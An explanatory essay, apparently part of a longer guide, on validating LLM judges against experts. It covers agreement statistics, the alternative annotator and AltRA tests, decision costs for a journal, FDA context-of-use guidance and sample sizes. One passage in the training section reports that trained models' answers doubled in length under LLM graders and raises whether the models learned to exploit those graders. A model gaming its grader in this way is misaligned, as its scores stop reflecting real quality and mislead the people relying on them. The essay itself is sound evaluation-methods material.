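In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 25 questions from their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It had agreed with human voters 85% of the time on the 2023 general chat questions. With 25 questions per field, the gap between the two fields could easily be chance. GPT-4 is also now a very old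 model, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

More recent results from medicine are higher on the whole. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found 13 studies that reported an agreement rate with experts. The rates range from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Five of them show how different the tasks are:

| Task | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Linking biomedical terms to entries in a database | 66% |
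| Rating mental-health counselling | 73% |
| Checking facts in summaries of hospital stays | 89% |
| Rating advice on lung cancer for adequacy and safety | 90% |
| Scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines | 96% |

The rates in this table span 30 points even though all the tasks are in healthcare, so the median doesn't help much to predict the rate for a new task. The two highest rates come from groups of three or four models that judged together. The review cites this as support for combining different models, but both tasks also had explicit criteria, which may matter as much as the number of judges.

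The rate also depends on what counts as agreement. In one of the reviewed studies, a judge matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but matched the majority in only 51%. The first standard is easy to meet when experts disagree. Suppose three experts give yes-or-no verdicts and split two to one on half of the cases. A judge that tosses a coin will match at least one expert on every split case and on half of the others, or 75% of all cases. It will match the majority in only 50%.

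### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can also be high because one verdict is much more common than the other. Two statistics, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, are meant to correct for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. They use different definitions of chance agreement, so they can give very different results for the same verdicts.

In an invented example, a toxicologist and an LLM judge each classify 100 analyses as sound or flawed:

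| | Toxicologist: sound | Toxicologist: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: sound | 85 | 7 |
| Judge: flawed | 5 | 3 |

They agree on 85 + 3 = 88 of the analyses. Both statistics have the form

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement, here 0.88, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

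For kappa, $p_e$ is how often the two would agree if each kept their own share of "sound" verdicts but handed them out at random. The judge calls 92% of the analyses sound and the toxicologist calls 90% sound, so

$$p_e = 0.92 \times 0.90 + 0.08 \times 0.10 = 0.836$$

and kappa is $(0.88 - 0.836)/(1 - 0.836)$, or about 0.27. Chance alone would produce nearly all of the agreement, on this definition.

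For AC1, $p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of "sound" verdicts, here 91%. This gives a chance agreement of only 0.164 and an AC1 of about 0.86. The formula is based on the assumption that raters seldom had to guess when most of their verdicts are the same.

Suppose the two raters classify another 100 analyses, about half of them flawed. They agree on "sound" 44 times and on "flawed" 44 times, and their 12 disagreements split 7 and 5 as before. Raw agreement is again 88%, but kappa and AC1 are now both 0.76. The last column below is for a judge that answers "sound" for every analysis in the first set.

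| | First set | Second set | Judge that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Flawed analyses caught | 3 of 10 | 44 of 51 | 0 of 10 |

Raw agreement is enough for someone who only wants to know how often the two verdicts match on cases like these. AC1 is roughly raw agreement with a deduction for guessing, and is useful when a rare verdict would make two raters who nearly always agree look unreliable. Kappa is a better guide to whether the judge separates flawed analyses from sound ones as the toxicologist does. A journal looking for rare flaws should be wary of AC1, because here it is higher for a judge that flags nothing than for one that catches three flaws.

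Kappa changes with the base rate even if the judge stays the same. The judge in the example of the 200 analyses, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, has a kappa of 0.72 when 20% of the analyses are flawed. If only 5% were flawed, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.43. A lower kappa in one field than in another may therefore mean only that flaws are rarer there.

Ten studies in the healthcare review reported kappas from 0.59 to 0.88. Raw agreement was 80% on the data that gave the lowest kappa. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered them. Some of this fall could come from a different mix of valid and invalid concepts, but the two kappas alone can't show how much. A study that prints the full table of counts avoids this problem because readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

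### How expert disagreement limits the comparison

How much experts agree depends on the question. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app, each with one answer from a physician and two from language models. Three physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated the risks. Some ratings covered the whole answer and others covered single sentences.

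The figures below are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters who guess choose every category equally often. The ranges come from combining the sentence ratings in two ways.

| | Whole answers | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

A physician can often check a single sentence against medical knowledge, but has to consider the rest of the answer to judge the sentence's relevance. To judge whether the answer covers the risks, the physician has to notice missing warnings. The choice of raters may also have contributed to the disagreement. The patients asked about primary care, but the six physicians, whom the researchers hired through a freelancing site, had specialties that included pathology, radiology and surgery.

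Bologna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same instructions as the physicians. On correctness and relevance, the model agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, which is a good result. On risks, the physicians' verdicts were so inconsistent that agreement with them would have meant little.

Disagreement among experts also limits how small an error rate anyone can demonstrate. Suppose two toxicologists each assess 90% of analyses correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of cases. A flawless judge would agree with each of them in only 90% of cases, so it would appear to be wrong 10% of the time. A journal that tolerates 5% errors could never show that this judge is good enough by comparing its verdicts with one toxicologist's.

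Using more experts can help. If three such toxicologists make mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right in about 97% of cases, so the flawless judge would appear to be wrong only about 3% of the time. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, the majority verdict is less of an improvement over a single expert's.

### The alternative annotator test

A journal can't tell from any of these figures whether the judge is good enough to take an expert's place. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It requires several experts, preferably at least three, who have judged the same cases. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 cases were often enough.

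The test begins by leaving out one expert and comparing that expert and the judge with the rest. The judge's score on a case is the share of the remaining experts whose verdict it matches:

$$S(f, x_i, j) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = h_k(x_i)\}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the judge's verdict on case $x_i$, $h_k(x_i)$ is expert $k$'s verdict, $m$ is the number of experts, and $j$ is the expert left out. The bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Expert $j$ is scored the same way, with $h_j$ in place of $f$.

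Suppose three toxicologists and a model each judge 100 analyses, and we compare the model and the first toxicologist with the other two. The model matches the other two better on 8 analyses, the first toxicologist matches them better on 14, and there are ties on the remaining 78. If ties count for both, the model is at least as good as the first toxicologist on 86% of the analyses, but she is at least as good as the model on 92%.

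The next step allows a margin, $\varepsilon$, because a model is much cheaper than an expert. The judge beats the left-out expert if there is good statistical evidence that

$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

where $\rho^f_j$ and $\rho^h_j$ are the two percentages, here 0.86 and 0.92. The difference between them is 0.06. With a margin of 0.2, a paired t-test gives a probability of about 0.002 of a result at least this favourable to the judge if the true difference were as large as the margin. The judge has a strong case against this toxicologist, even though she was closer to her colleagues than it was.

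The procedure then repeats, leaving out each of the other toxicologists in turn. Each test gives the judge another chance to win by luck, so Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. With three experts, it compares the smallest of the three probabilities with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. It then counts a win for the largest probability that is within its limit and for every smaller one. If the three probabilities are 0.002, 0.012 and 0.20, the judge beats two of the three toxicologists and passes the test, which requires it to beat at least half.

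The result depends heavily on the margin. If the margin in this example were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the first probability would be just under 0.029, and the judge would no longer beat that toxicologist after the correction. Calderon and colleagues tested four models with a range of margins. Every model failed on nearly every dataset when the margin was below 0.05, and almost all passed when it was above 0.3.

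Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for members of the public, mainly because experts cost more. This makes sense for labelling a large dataset but is harder to defend for a consequential decision, because it gives the judge the most leeway in the work that requires the most expertise. With a margin of 0.2, a large enough study would count a win for the judge even if, out of 100 cases, the expert was closer to her colleagues in almost 20 more cases than the judge was. They do accept other margins if researchers can justify them, for example by how serious mistakes would be.

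Passing the test supports replacing one expert with the model, but not a whole panel. If three toxicologists are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a judge that is also right 90% of the time may well pass. A journal that replaced the majority vote of all three with this judge would raise its error rate from about 3% to 10%.

#### Results for different questions

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. The exception was a set of chat questions from 2023, on which no model beat any of the three experts in the main experiment. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict on 68% of the comparisons in this set, about as often as two experts agreed with each other (66%). Too little data may partly explain the failure, because only about two experts had judged each comparison and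 the test usually relied on one colleague's verdict.

The same model could pass on one question about a case and fail on another. For images of skin lesions annotated by undergraduates, all four models that could read images passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether a border was irregular. For replies to young queer people asking for support, every model passed on sensitivity, but no model passed on four of the other nine questions.

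Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend a separate test for each field, with a correction for the total number of comparisons. Five fields with three experts each require 15 comparisons, and the result would be the number of fields in which the judge passes, such as three of the five. Calderon and colleagues leave open what to do when there are hundreds of fields and too few experts to test them all.

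The test can also pass a useless judge when one verdict is rare. Suppose that all three toxicologists mark the same 20 of 200 analyses as flawed and the rest as sound. A judge that flags nothing does worse than each expert only on those 20, so the difference is 0.10, which is well within the margin of 0.2, and the judge would beat all three toxicologists.

Something similar happened with a set of news summaries. Experts gave 89% of them the top mark for factual consistency. Mistral's small model also gave mostly top marks and passed the test for consistency, although its marks were almost uncorrelated with the experts' over the whole set. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to cases whose majority verdict is rare, so that each verdict counts equally overall. In the toxicology example, this would raise the difference from 0.10 to 0.50, and the judge would fail. A journal looking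 for uncommon flaws should use this weighted version.

### Experts who judged different cases

A journal's past reviews usually don't suit the alternative annotator test, because different experts read different papers. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by comparing panels of verdicts instead of individual experts. Each case needs at least three human verdicts, but it doesn't matter who gave them.

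The AltRA-Test draws a random sample of the cases, with repeats allowed, and picks three human verdicts for each. It then makes a copy of this panel and replaces one verdict on each case with the model's. For both panels, it calculates Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, which works with any number of raters. The whole process runs several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the runs,

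$$R_m + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > R_h$$

where $R_h$ is the agreement in the all-human panel and $R_m$ is the agreement in the mixed panel. The margin is 10% of the human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01, and if it is 0.40, the margin is 0.06. This is an improvement on a fixed margin, because the judge gets less leeway where experts agree.

The 10% refers to the whole panel, in which two of the three pairs of verdicts now involve the model. If the model gives each verdict about as often as the experts do, it can disagree with an expert about 15% more often than two experts disagree with each other. For example, if two experts disagree on 20% of cases, the model can disagree with an expert on about 23%.

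Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 when the best prompt was used for each combination. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61.

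More accurate models do seem more likely to pass the test. In simulations with known right answers and 200 cases, models that were more accurate than the human raters passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed less than 5% of the time. One of the real datasets, a collection of small photographs, also has known answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people label such photographs correctly 94% of the time, so it is weaker evidence about fields where experts are often wrong.

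The test doesn't work when the experts barely agree, because the margin grows with disagreement. Once human agreement falls below 0.1, a model that answers at random can pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. If a journal's experts agree less than that, it first needs better instructions or a narrower question, because their verdicts share little that a judge could match.

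### A test in German law

*BenGER* applies the alternative annotator test in a field where experts are known to disagree. Five legal reviewers graded 45 solutions to exam problems without knowing who had written them, and each solution was graded by three of the reviewers. People had written 15 of the solutions unaided and 15 with the help of AI, and language models had written the other 15. The main judge's grades correlated with the human grades at 0.76, with a kappa of 0.60.

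Of the six models that served as judges, two from different companies met the test's standard for replacing a single reviewer on human-written solutions. This is a stronger result than the correlation because it accounts for disagreement among the reviewers. However, the sample was small. Each reviewer graded only 18 human-written solutions on average, even counting those written with AI help, and the usual form of the test needs at least 30 cases per expert.

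The benchmark's main purpose is to grade solutions written by language models, so passing a test on human-written solutions is not enough. The two kinds of solution may contain different mistakes. *BenGER* notes that fluent writing can hide a missing step in the argument, and in the Polish exam, GPT-4o gave high marks to three model-written judgments that the examiners failed. A law school would have some evidence for using these judges to grade its students' work, but a company that wanted to compare chatbots would need a test on more than 15 chatbot-written solutions.

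### When the experts are wrong

A judge that matches the experts will also match their mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets the highest possible score on their measure by always giving the experts' majority verdict. A judge therefore can't raise its score by being right when the majority is wrong.

The test penalises a judge most for being right when none of the experts is right. Suppose an analysis has a real flaw, and the judge and one of the three toxicologists notice it. When the test leaves her out, neither she nor the judge matches the other two. When it leaves out one of the others, that toxicologist and the judge each match one of the two who remain. The judge therefore ties all three comparisons, though it would have won one by siding with the majority. If none of the toxicologists notices the flaw, the judge loses all three comparisons, just as it would for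 a false alarm.

This objection matters less when the experts' mistakes are unrelated, because few flaws then escape all of them, and matching the experts is a reasonable minimum for a journal that now relies on them. The objection is much more serious when a whole field makes the same mistake, such as using an outdated safety limit. A model that has learned the outdated limit from the field's papers will agree with the experts and pass the test. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with people.

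Sometimes a minority disagrees because it has different values or experiences, and no later discovery will show who was right. Omar and colleagues tested models on conversations that people from 13 demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the ratings. When they ran the test separately for each group, only Google's Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Separate tests are better if the judge is supposed to represent each group. For factual questions, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the more expert raters, which helps if the minority is the people who know the subject best.

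The most direct way to find out whether the judge or the experts are right is to re-examine the cases where they differ. In the example of the 200 toxicology analyses, the judge flagged 16 that the panel had called sound. Suppose the toxicologists reread these 16 and find that 6 have a serious flaw after all. The judge has then caught 42 of 46 flawed analyses, and its false alarms fall from 16 to 10. Its sensitivity rises from 90% to 91%, and its specificity from 90% to 94%.

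These corrected figures are too favourable to the model if the toxicologists reread only the cases where they disagreed with it, because flaws that both missed stay hidden. They should also reread a random sample of the cases that both called sound. They shouldn't know which verdict came from the model, since they might defend their own or give in to a fluent explanation.

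## Validating an evaluator for a particular decision

Rereading the disputed cases gives the journal better estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Whether those rates are high enough still depends on the decision, as the example of the 200 analyses showed, and on how much harm each kind of error does.

### One judge and two decisions

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 50 of which have a serious flaw, and its judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%.

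| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Passed | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 papers the judge flags (32%) are flawed, compared with 69% in the earlier example, where flaws were more common. Its passes are much more dependable, since only 5 of the 860 papers it passes (0.6%) are flawed.

If the journal uses the flags to choose which papers an expert reads first, she finds 45 of the 50 flawed papers in her first 140, compared with about 7 in a random order. But if the journal rejects every flagged paper, about two in three of its rejections are mistakes.

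Measuring the harm of each error in hours of the expert's time makes the comparison more exact. Suppose she needs an hour per paper and recognises every flaw. Suppose also that publishing a flawed paper and rejecting a sound one each do as much harm as wasting 50 hours of her time.

| Policy | Cost in hours |
|---|---|
| Publish everything | 50 × 50 = 2,500 |
| Expert reads everything | 1,000 |
| Expert reads only the flagged papers | 140 + 5 × 50 = 390 |
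| Reject the flagged papers unread | 95 × 50 + 5 × 50 = 5,000 |

The judge saves a lot of time when it selects which papers the expert reads, but letting it reject papers by itself is worse for the journal than publishing everything unchecked.

The reason is that the two actions need different levels of certainty. If $p$ is the probability that a paper is flawed, then

$$\text{reading beats publishing if } p > \frac{c}{L}, \qquad \text{rejecting beats publishing if } p > \frac{R}{R+L}$$

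where $c$ is the cost of reading a paper, $L$ is the harm of publishing a flawed one and $R$ is the harm of rejecting a sound one. Here the thresholds are 2% and 50%. A flagged paper has a 32% chance of being flawed, so it is worth reading but shouldn't be rejected unread. A passed paper, at 0.6%, isn't even worth reading.

Different assumptions would change these results. For example, if rejected authors could easily publish elsewhere, so that $R$ was only 10 hours, the second threshold would fall to 17%. Rejecting the flagged papers would then lose 1,200 hours, which is better than publishing everything but still three times as many hours as having the expert read them.

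A judge would have to be much more specific to reject papers by itself. To catch 45 flawed papers while keeping mistakes to 10% of rejections, it could wrongly reject at most 5 of the 950 sound ones, which is a specificity of about 99.5%. A judge that gives a numerical score may get closer to this, because the journal can set a low cut-off for sending a paper to the expert and a much higher one for rejecting it. The judge would then reject few papers, and the journal would need to test each cut-off separately.

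### Training with an error-prone grader

Companies also use LLM judges to train other models, and an error-prone judge may be good enough for that. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen3 models to answer questions in medicine, law and finance, with a grader in place of an answer key. Each model in training wrote eight answers to each question, and the grader decided which criteria in a rubric each answer met. They used twelve models as graders. Three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) supplied the reference verdicts and scored the trained models.

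These are some of the results for hard medical questions and the largest of the trained models:

| Grader | Agreement with the reference models | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 |
| No training | | 0.16 |

A grader that disagreed with the references on 35% of its verdicts still produced most of the improvement, but other graders made the trained model worse. LFM2 24B did little better than chance, and when it graded the smallest trained model, that model's score fell from 0.08 to 0.03 and its answers shrank to almost nothing. Qwen3 8B agreed with the references 77% of the time but still made the model much worse, and Plesner and colleagues don't know why.

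Gemma 4 26B's average score across all three fields was within about one point out of 100 of the best grader's, and grading with it costs an estimated 1% as much as grading with the reference models. This slightly overstates its performance, because the researchers picked it after seeing the results. They also didn't repeat the training runs in a controlled way, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

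It makes sense that training can tolerate so many errors. Suppose that an answer really meets a share $t$ of its criteria, that all criteria have equal weight, and that the grader makes errors at fixed rates. The average share it reports is

$$(1 - \text{specificity}) + (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)\,t$$

where sensitivity is the grader's accuracy on criteria that the answer meets, and specificity is its accuracy on the others. With both at 90%, this is $0.1 + 0.8t$. Better answers therefore get higher scores on average, though the differences are smaller than they should be. The constant 0.1 has no effect, because the training method subtracts the average score of the eight answers. Chance errors in single verdicts also tend to cancel out over a full run, which involves about 96,000 answers. The scores stop carrying information only when sensitivity and specificity add up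 to 1, as they do for a coin toss.

Errors in a journal's verdicts don't average out in this way, because each verdict decides what happens to a particular paper. An author whose paper the judge wrongly rejected isn't helped by a correct verdict on someone else's. The journal could use the judge's known error rates to estimate what share of its submissions are flawed, but no such correction can show which 95 of the 140 flagged papers are sound.

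Systematic errors in a grader also do more harm in training than random ones. If a grader scores long answers too highly, for example, the model learns to write long answers. In law and finance, the average answer roughly doubled in length and came close to the 5,000-token limit (a token is a word or part of one), whichever grader the researchers used. They couldn't tell whether the extra text was useful, and they didn't test whether the models had learned to exploit their graders. The references were also language models, so the scores in the table may share the graders' biases.

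### Context of use in drug regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has proposed a procedure that begins with the decision. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It defines a model's credibility as trust, based on evidence, in the model's performance for a particular "context of use". The context of use is the specific role and scope of the model in answering a question. The draft has seven steps:

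1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The software vendor IntuitionLabs summarises model risk as a combination of how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The FDA adapted this idea from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. The higher the risk, the stricter the tests, acceptance criteria and documentation should be.

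One use FDA lists is evaluating reports of side effects from drugs already on the market. Suppose a company has a judge sort these reports so that a physician reads the most serious ones first. The judge has little influence, because the physician eventually reads them all. Now suppose the company lets the same judge close reports that nobody else will read. A missed danger would be just as serious as before, but this use needs far stronger evidence because the judge has much more influence.

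A model can also have more influence in practice than anyone planned. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used an AI tool to write product specifications and manufacturing procedures. When FDA investigators found gaps in how the company had validated its manufacturing process, company representatives allegedly said they hadn't known about the requirements because the AI hadn't flagged them. They seem to have treated the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was missing. A journal's editors could easily do the same with papers that a judge passes, even if the judge's official role is only to suggest problems.

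The guidance still appears to be a draft. FDA labelled it "not for implementation" on a March 2026 copy of its page, and the health department's portal still listed it as a draft in July. In November, FDA (2026) still described a regulatory framework for AI as a key priority. According to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026), high-level turnover at the agency has made it uncertain how quickly its AI plans will move. Even a final version would contain recommendations rather than binding rules.

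The idea of a context of use has since spread. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published joint principles for AI in drug development, which call for a clear context of use and a risk-based approach. Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) notes that companies can choose whether to follow them. The seven steps would also suit a journal well, though none of this guidance applies to journals.

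### The decision, the tolerance and the cases

A journal should begin its own validation study by writing down what it will do with each verdict, how much harm each kind of error would do and how many errors it can accept. In the example of the 1,000 papers, the journal might have an expert read every flagged paper, let the others go ahead without her, and accept serious flaws in at most 2% of those others. It might also limit the flags to 20% of submissions, so that she has time to read the flagged papers. It should set these limits before anyone sees the results, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

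The test cases should come from the journal's actual submissions, ideally a random sample from recent months. Exam questions are easier to obtain but can be quite different from real work. Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, tested 13 models on the rules for shipping dangerous goods by sea. Most of their questions came from an industry training course. They had to leave out 89 of its 609 current questions because these referred to images, although checking labels and packing by eye is a large part of the job. Real queries are also messier, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, and may depend on facts that aren't in the rules, such as how someone packed a container.

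A journal would make a similar mistake if its study left out papers that the judge refused to read or that were too long for it.

A random sample will contain few rare or difficult cases, so the journal may want to add some, such as papers with known errors or types of study that it seldom receives. It should report the results for these papers separately, because including them in the main results could make the judge's flags seem more reliable than they are in normal use. If half of the test papers were flawed, 90% of the flags from the judge in the example would be correct, compared with only 32% in normal use.

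### How many cases

A small study can't show that errors are rare. If the judge makes no errors in $n$ cases, the upper 95% limit is the error rate $p$ at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 cases, the limit is about 1%. If the judge does make some errors, the journal can use the Wilson interval, which is

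$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed error rate and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Result | Range for the true error rate |
|---|---|
| No errors in 30 cases | up to about 10% |
| No errors in 50 cases | up to about 6% |
| No errors in 300 cases | up to about 1% |
| 10 errors in 100 cases | about 6% to 17% |
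| 50 errors in 500 cases | about 8% to 13% |

The practitioner's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (hamel.dev) suggests starting with about 30 examples and adding more until no new kinds of failure appear. This is a good way to find out what goes wrong, but 30 cases are far too few to measure how often. In a check by Plesner and colleagues, two people reviewed 50 of Claude's reference verdicts and found no errors. The table shows that the error rate could still be as high as 6%, even if the reviewers missed nothing.

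Only cases in which a given error was possible help measure how often the judge makes it. For missed flaws, those cases are the flawed papers, and 300 random submissions would contain only about 15. If the judge caught all 15, it could still be missing up to 18% of flaws in general. An expert would have to read about 2,000 random papers to find 100 flawed ones.

The journal can avoid much of this work by measuring the share of flawed papers among those the judge passes, since its decision depends on that share. If it tolerates 1%, checking 300 passed papers and finding none flawed would be enough. But the judge in the example would probably fail this test. Although only 0.6% of the papers it passes are flawed, the chance of finding none in 300 is just 17%.

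A useful study has to be large enough that a good judge is likely to pass it. With a tolerance of 2% and a sample of 500 passed papers, the journal could accept up to 4 flawed ones and still be confident that the true rate of flawed papers was below 2%. The judge would then pass the study about 83% of the time. Reading 500 papers takes the expert 500 hours, roughly the time the judge would save her on the next 600 submissions.

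These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Ten verdicts on different parts of the same paper provide less evidence than one verdict on each of ten papers, because a single misunderstanding of the paper could affect every verdict on it.

### Blind expert verdicts

Experts should give their verdicts without seeing the judge's. Showing them the judge's verdict and asking whether they agree is quicker, but this measures whether they find the verdict acceptable, and they may accept one they would not have given themselves.

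The maritime study has this weakness. Part of the test required written answers, which Gemini 2.5 Flash graded as correct, partly correct or incorrect. To check Gemini's judgment, Thomas and colleagues had it score 90 answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities and explain each score. Two experts then rated how far they agreed with 100 of these scores. One expert broadly agreed with 74% of them (95% interval 65% to 82%), and the other with 71% (61% to 79%).

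Thomas and colleagues are too generous when they conclude that the judge "tracks human grading closely". The experts could see the judge's score and explanation, yet more than a quarter of the scores did not get their broad agreement. Someone grading the same answers blind might have disagreed more often. The two experts mostly agreed with each other about the scores (a weighted kappa of 0.79), but the same score and explanation could have swayed them both.

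The check also tested a different task from the one the benchmark required, which was judging whether answers were correct. Its five qualities included clarity, conciseness and coherence, so only about 20 of the 100 scores would have been for factual accuracy. All the answers in the check came from three strong commercial models, but in the benchmark the judge also graded much weaker ones. And the acceptance rates don't show whether the judge was too lenient or too strict, which matters a great deal when a wrong answer could lead to a fire at sea.

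A better check would have taken little more effort. The two experts could have graded 100 answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which model wrote each answer. The researchers could then have counted how many wrong answers the judge accepted and how many right ones it rejected. If they had wanted the judge to replace one of the experts, they could also have used a test designed for that, such as the alternative annotator test.

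Experts can benefit from seeing the judge's reasoning at an earlier stage. The hamel.dev guide describes a judge for database queries at the software company Honeycomb. Its expert, Phillip Carter, read the judge's criticisms while writing his own, and said they made him realise that he "wasn't being consistent" about some unusual cases. This probably improved the standard, but the final agreement of over 90%, reached after three rounds of changes to the prompt, may partly reflect Carter's grading shifting toward the judge's. A journal could have its experts read the judge's reasoning and revise its prompt while the rubric is being written, then freeze the rubric and have the experts grade new papers without seeing the judge's output.

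### Separate cases for tuning and testing

The journal also needs the new papers because each time it changes the prompt to fix a mistake, it fits the judge more closely to the papers it is using. Part of the resulting improvement on those papers will be luck.

Suppose the journal tries 20 prompts on the same 100 papers, and every prompt has a true error rate of 10%. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically show an error rate of about 5%. The journal would think it had halved its errors when it had only picked the prompt that happened to do best on those papers. In practice, different prompts for the same model often fail on the same papers, which makes the effect smaller, but the best prompt's measured error rate will still tend to be too low.

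The solution is to set the test papers aside at the start and use them only once, after the model, the prompt and the cut-off are final. They also can't serve as worked examples in the prompt. If the judge fails and the journal uses the failures to improve it, those papers become tuning material, and the next test needs new ones. Test papers are hard to replace when experts are scarce, so it makes sense to tune mostly on a small set and save the larger one for the test.

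### Results by subfield

An average can hide a serious weakness in one part of a field. In the maritime study, the models did well on multiple-choice questions about classifying substances and completing documents, with averages of 82% to 85% on the three easiest topics. They averaged about 50% on questions about where to stow dangerous goods on a ship and how to keep incompatible ones apart. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 75.5% overall, just above the course's pass mark of 75%. It scored 82.3% on the questions for people who pack cargo but 70.8% on those for people who load ships, who are closer to the danger.

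The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a similar problem. It scored 89.6% at looking up the properties of dangerous goods but 51.5% on the codes for where to stow them. Those codes counted for 2.6% of the total, so getting about half of them wrong lowered the model's overall score by only 1.3 points. These results are for answering questions rather than judging answers, but an average would hide a judge's weak areas in the same way.

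A journal should therefore report both kinds of error for each subfield, with the number of cases. Dividing the sample this way leaves few test papers in each subfield. If 300 test papers cover six subfields equally, each has 50, and even if the model makes no mistakes on those 50, its true error rate in that subfield could be as high as 6%. The journal can put more of its test papers into the subfields where mistakes would do the most harm, and keep sending an expert the papers from subfields it can't test adequately.

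### Fixing the version and testing again

Small changes to the system can alter its error rates, so the journal should record and hold constant every part of it, including the model's version, the cut-off and settings that look minor. In the maritime study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.9% on the multiple-choice questions with its reasoning turned off and 90.1% at the lowest reasoning setting.

Settings can also change a strong judge's verdicts. Plesner and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade medical answers both one criterion at a time with moderate reasoning and up to three at a time with little reasoning. The verdicts differed between the two settings in 4.5% of cases. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs, but a journal that tolerates a 5% error rate can't ignore a change of that size.

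The journal should decide in advance what will trigger a new test. One trigger is a change to any part of the system, and the hamel.dev guide and Thomas and colleagues both recommend testing again when the model changes. Another is a change in the submissions, such as a new subfield or a sudden increase in papers written with AI. A third is a change in the field's own standards. For example, the international code for dangerous goods has a new edition every two years, and the next one takes effect in January 2027. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the last revision changed less than 0.5% of the content, so a judge of shipping documents might need only a short test on the new provisions.

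When only the system has changed, the journal can start by running the new version on the old test papers. It already has the experts' verdicts on them, so it can see at once whether the new version makes more or fewer errors. It still needs some recent papers, because the old ones can't show how the submissions have changed.

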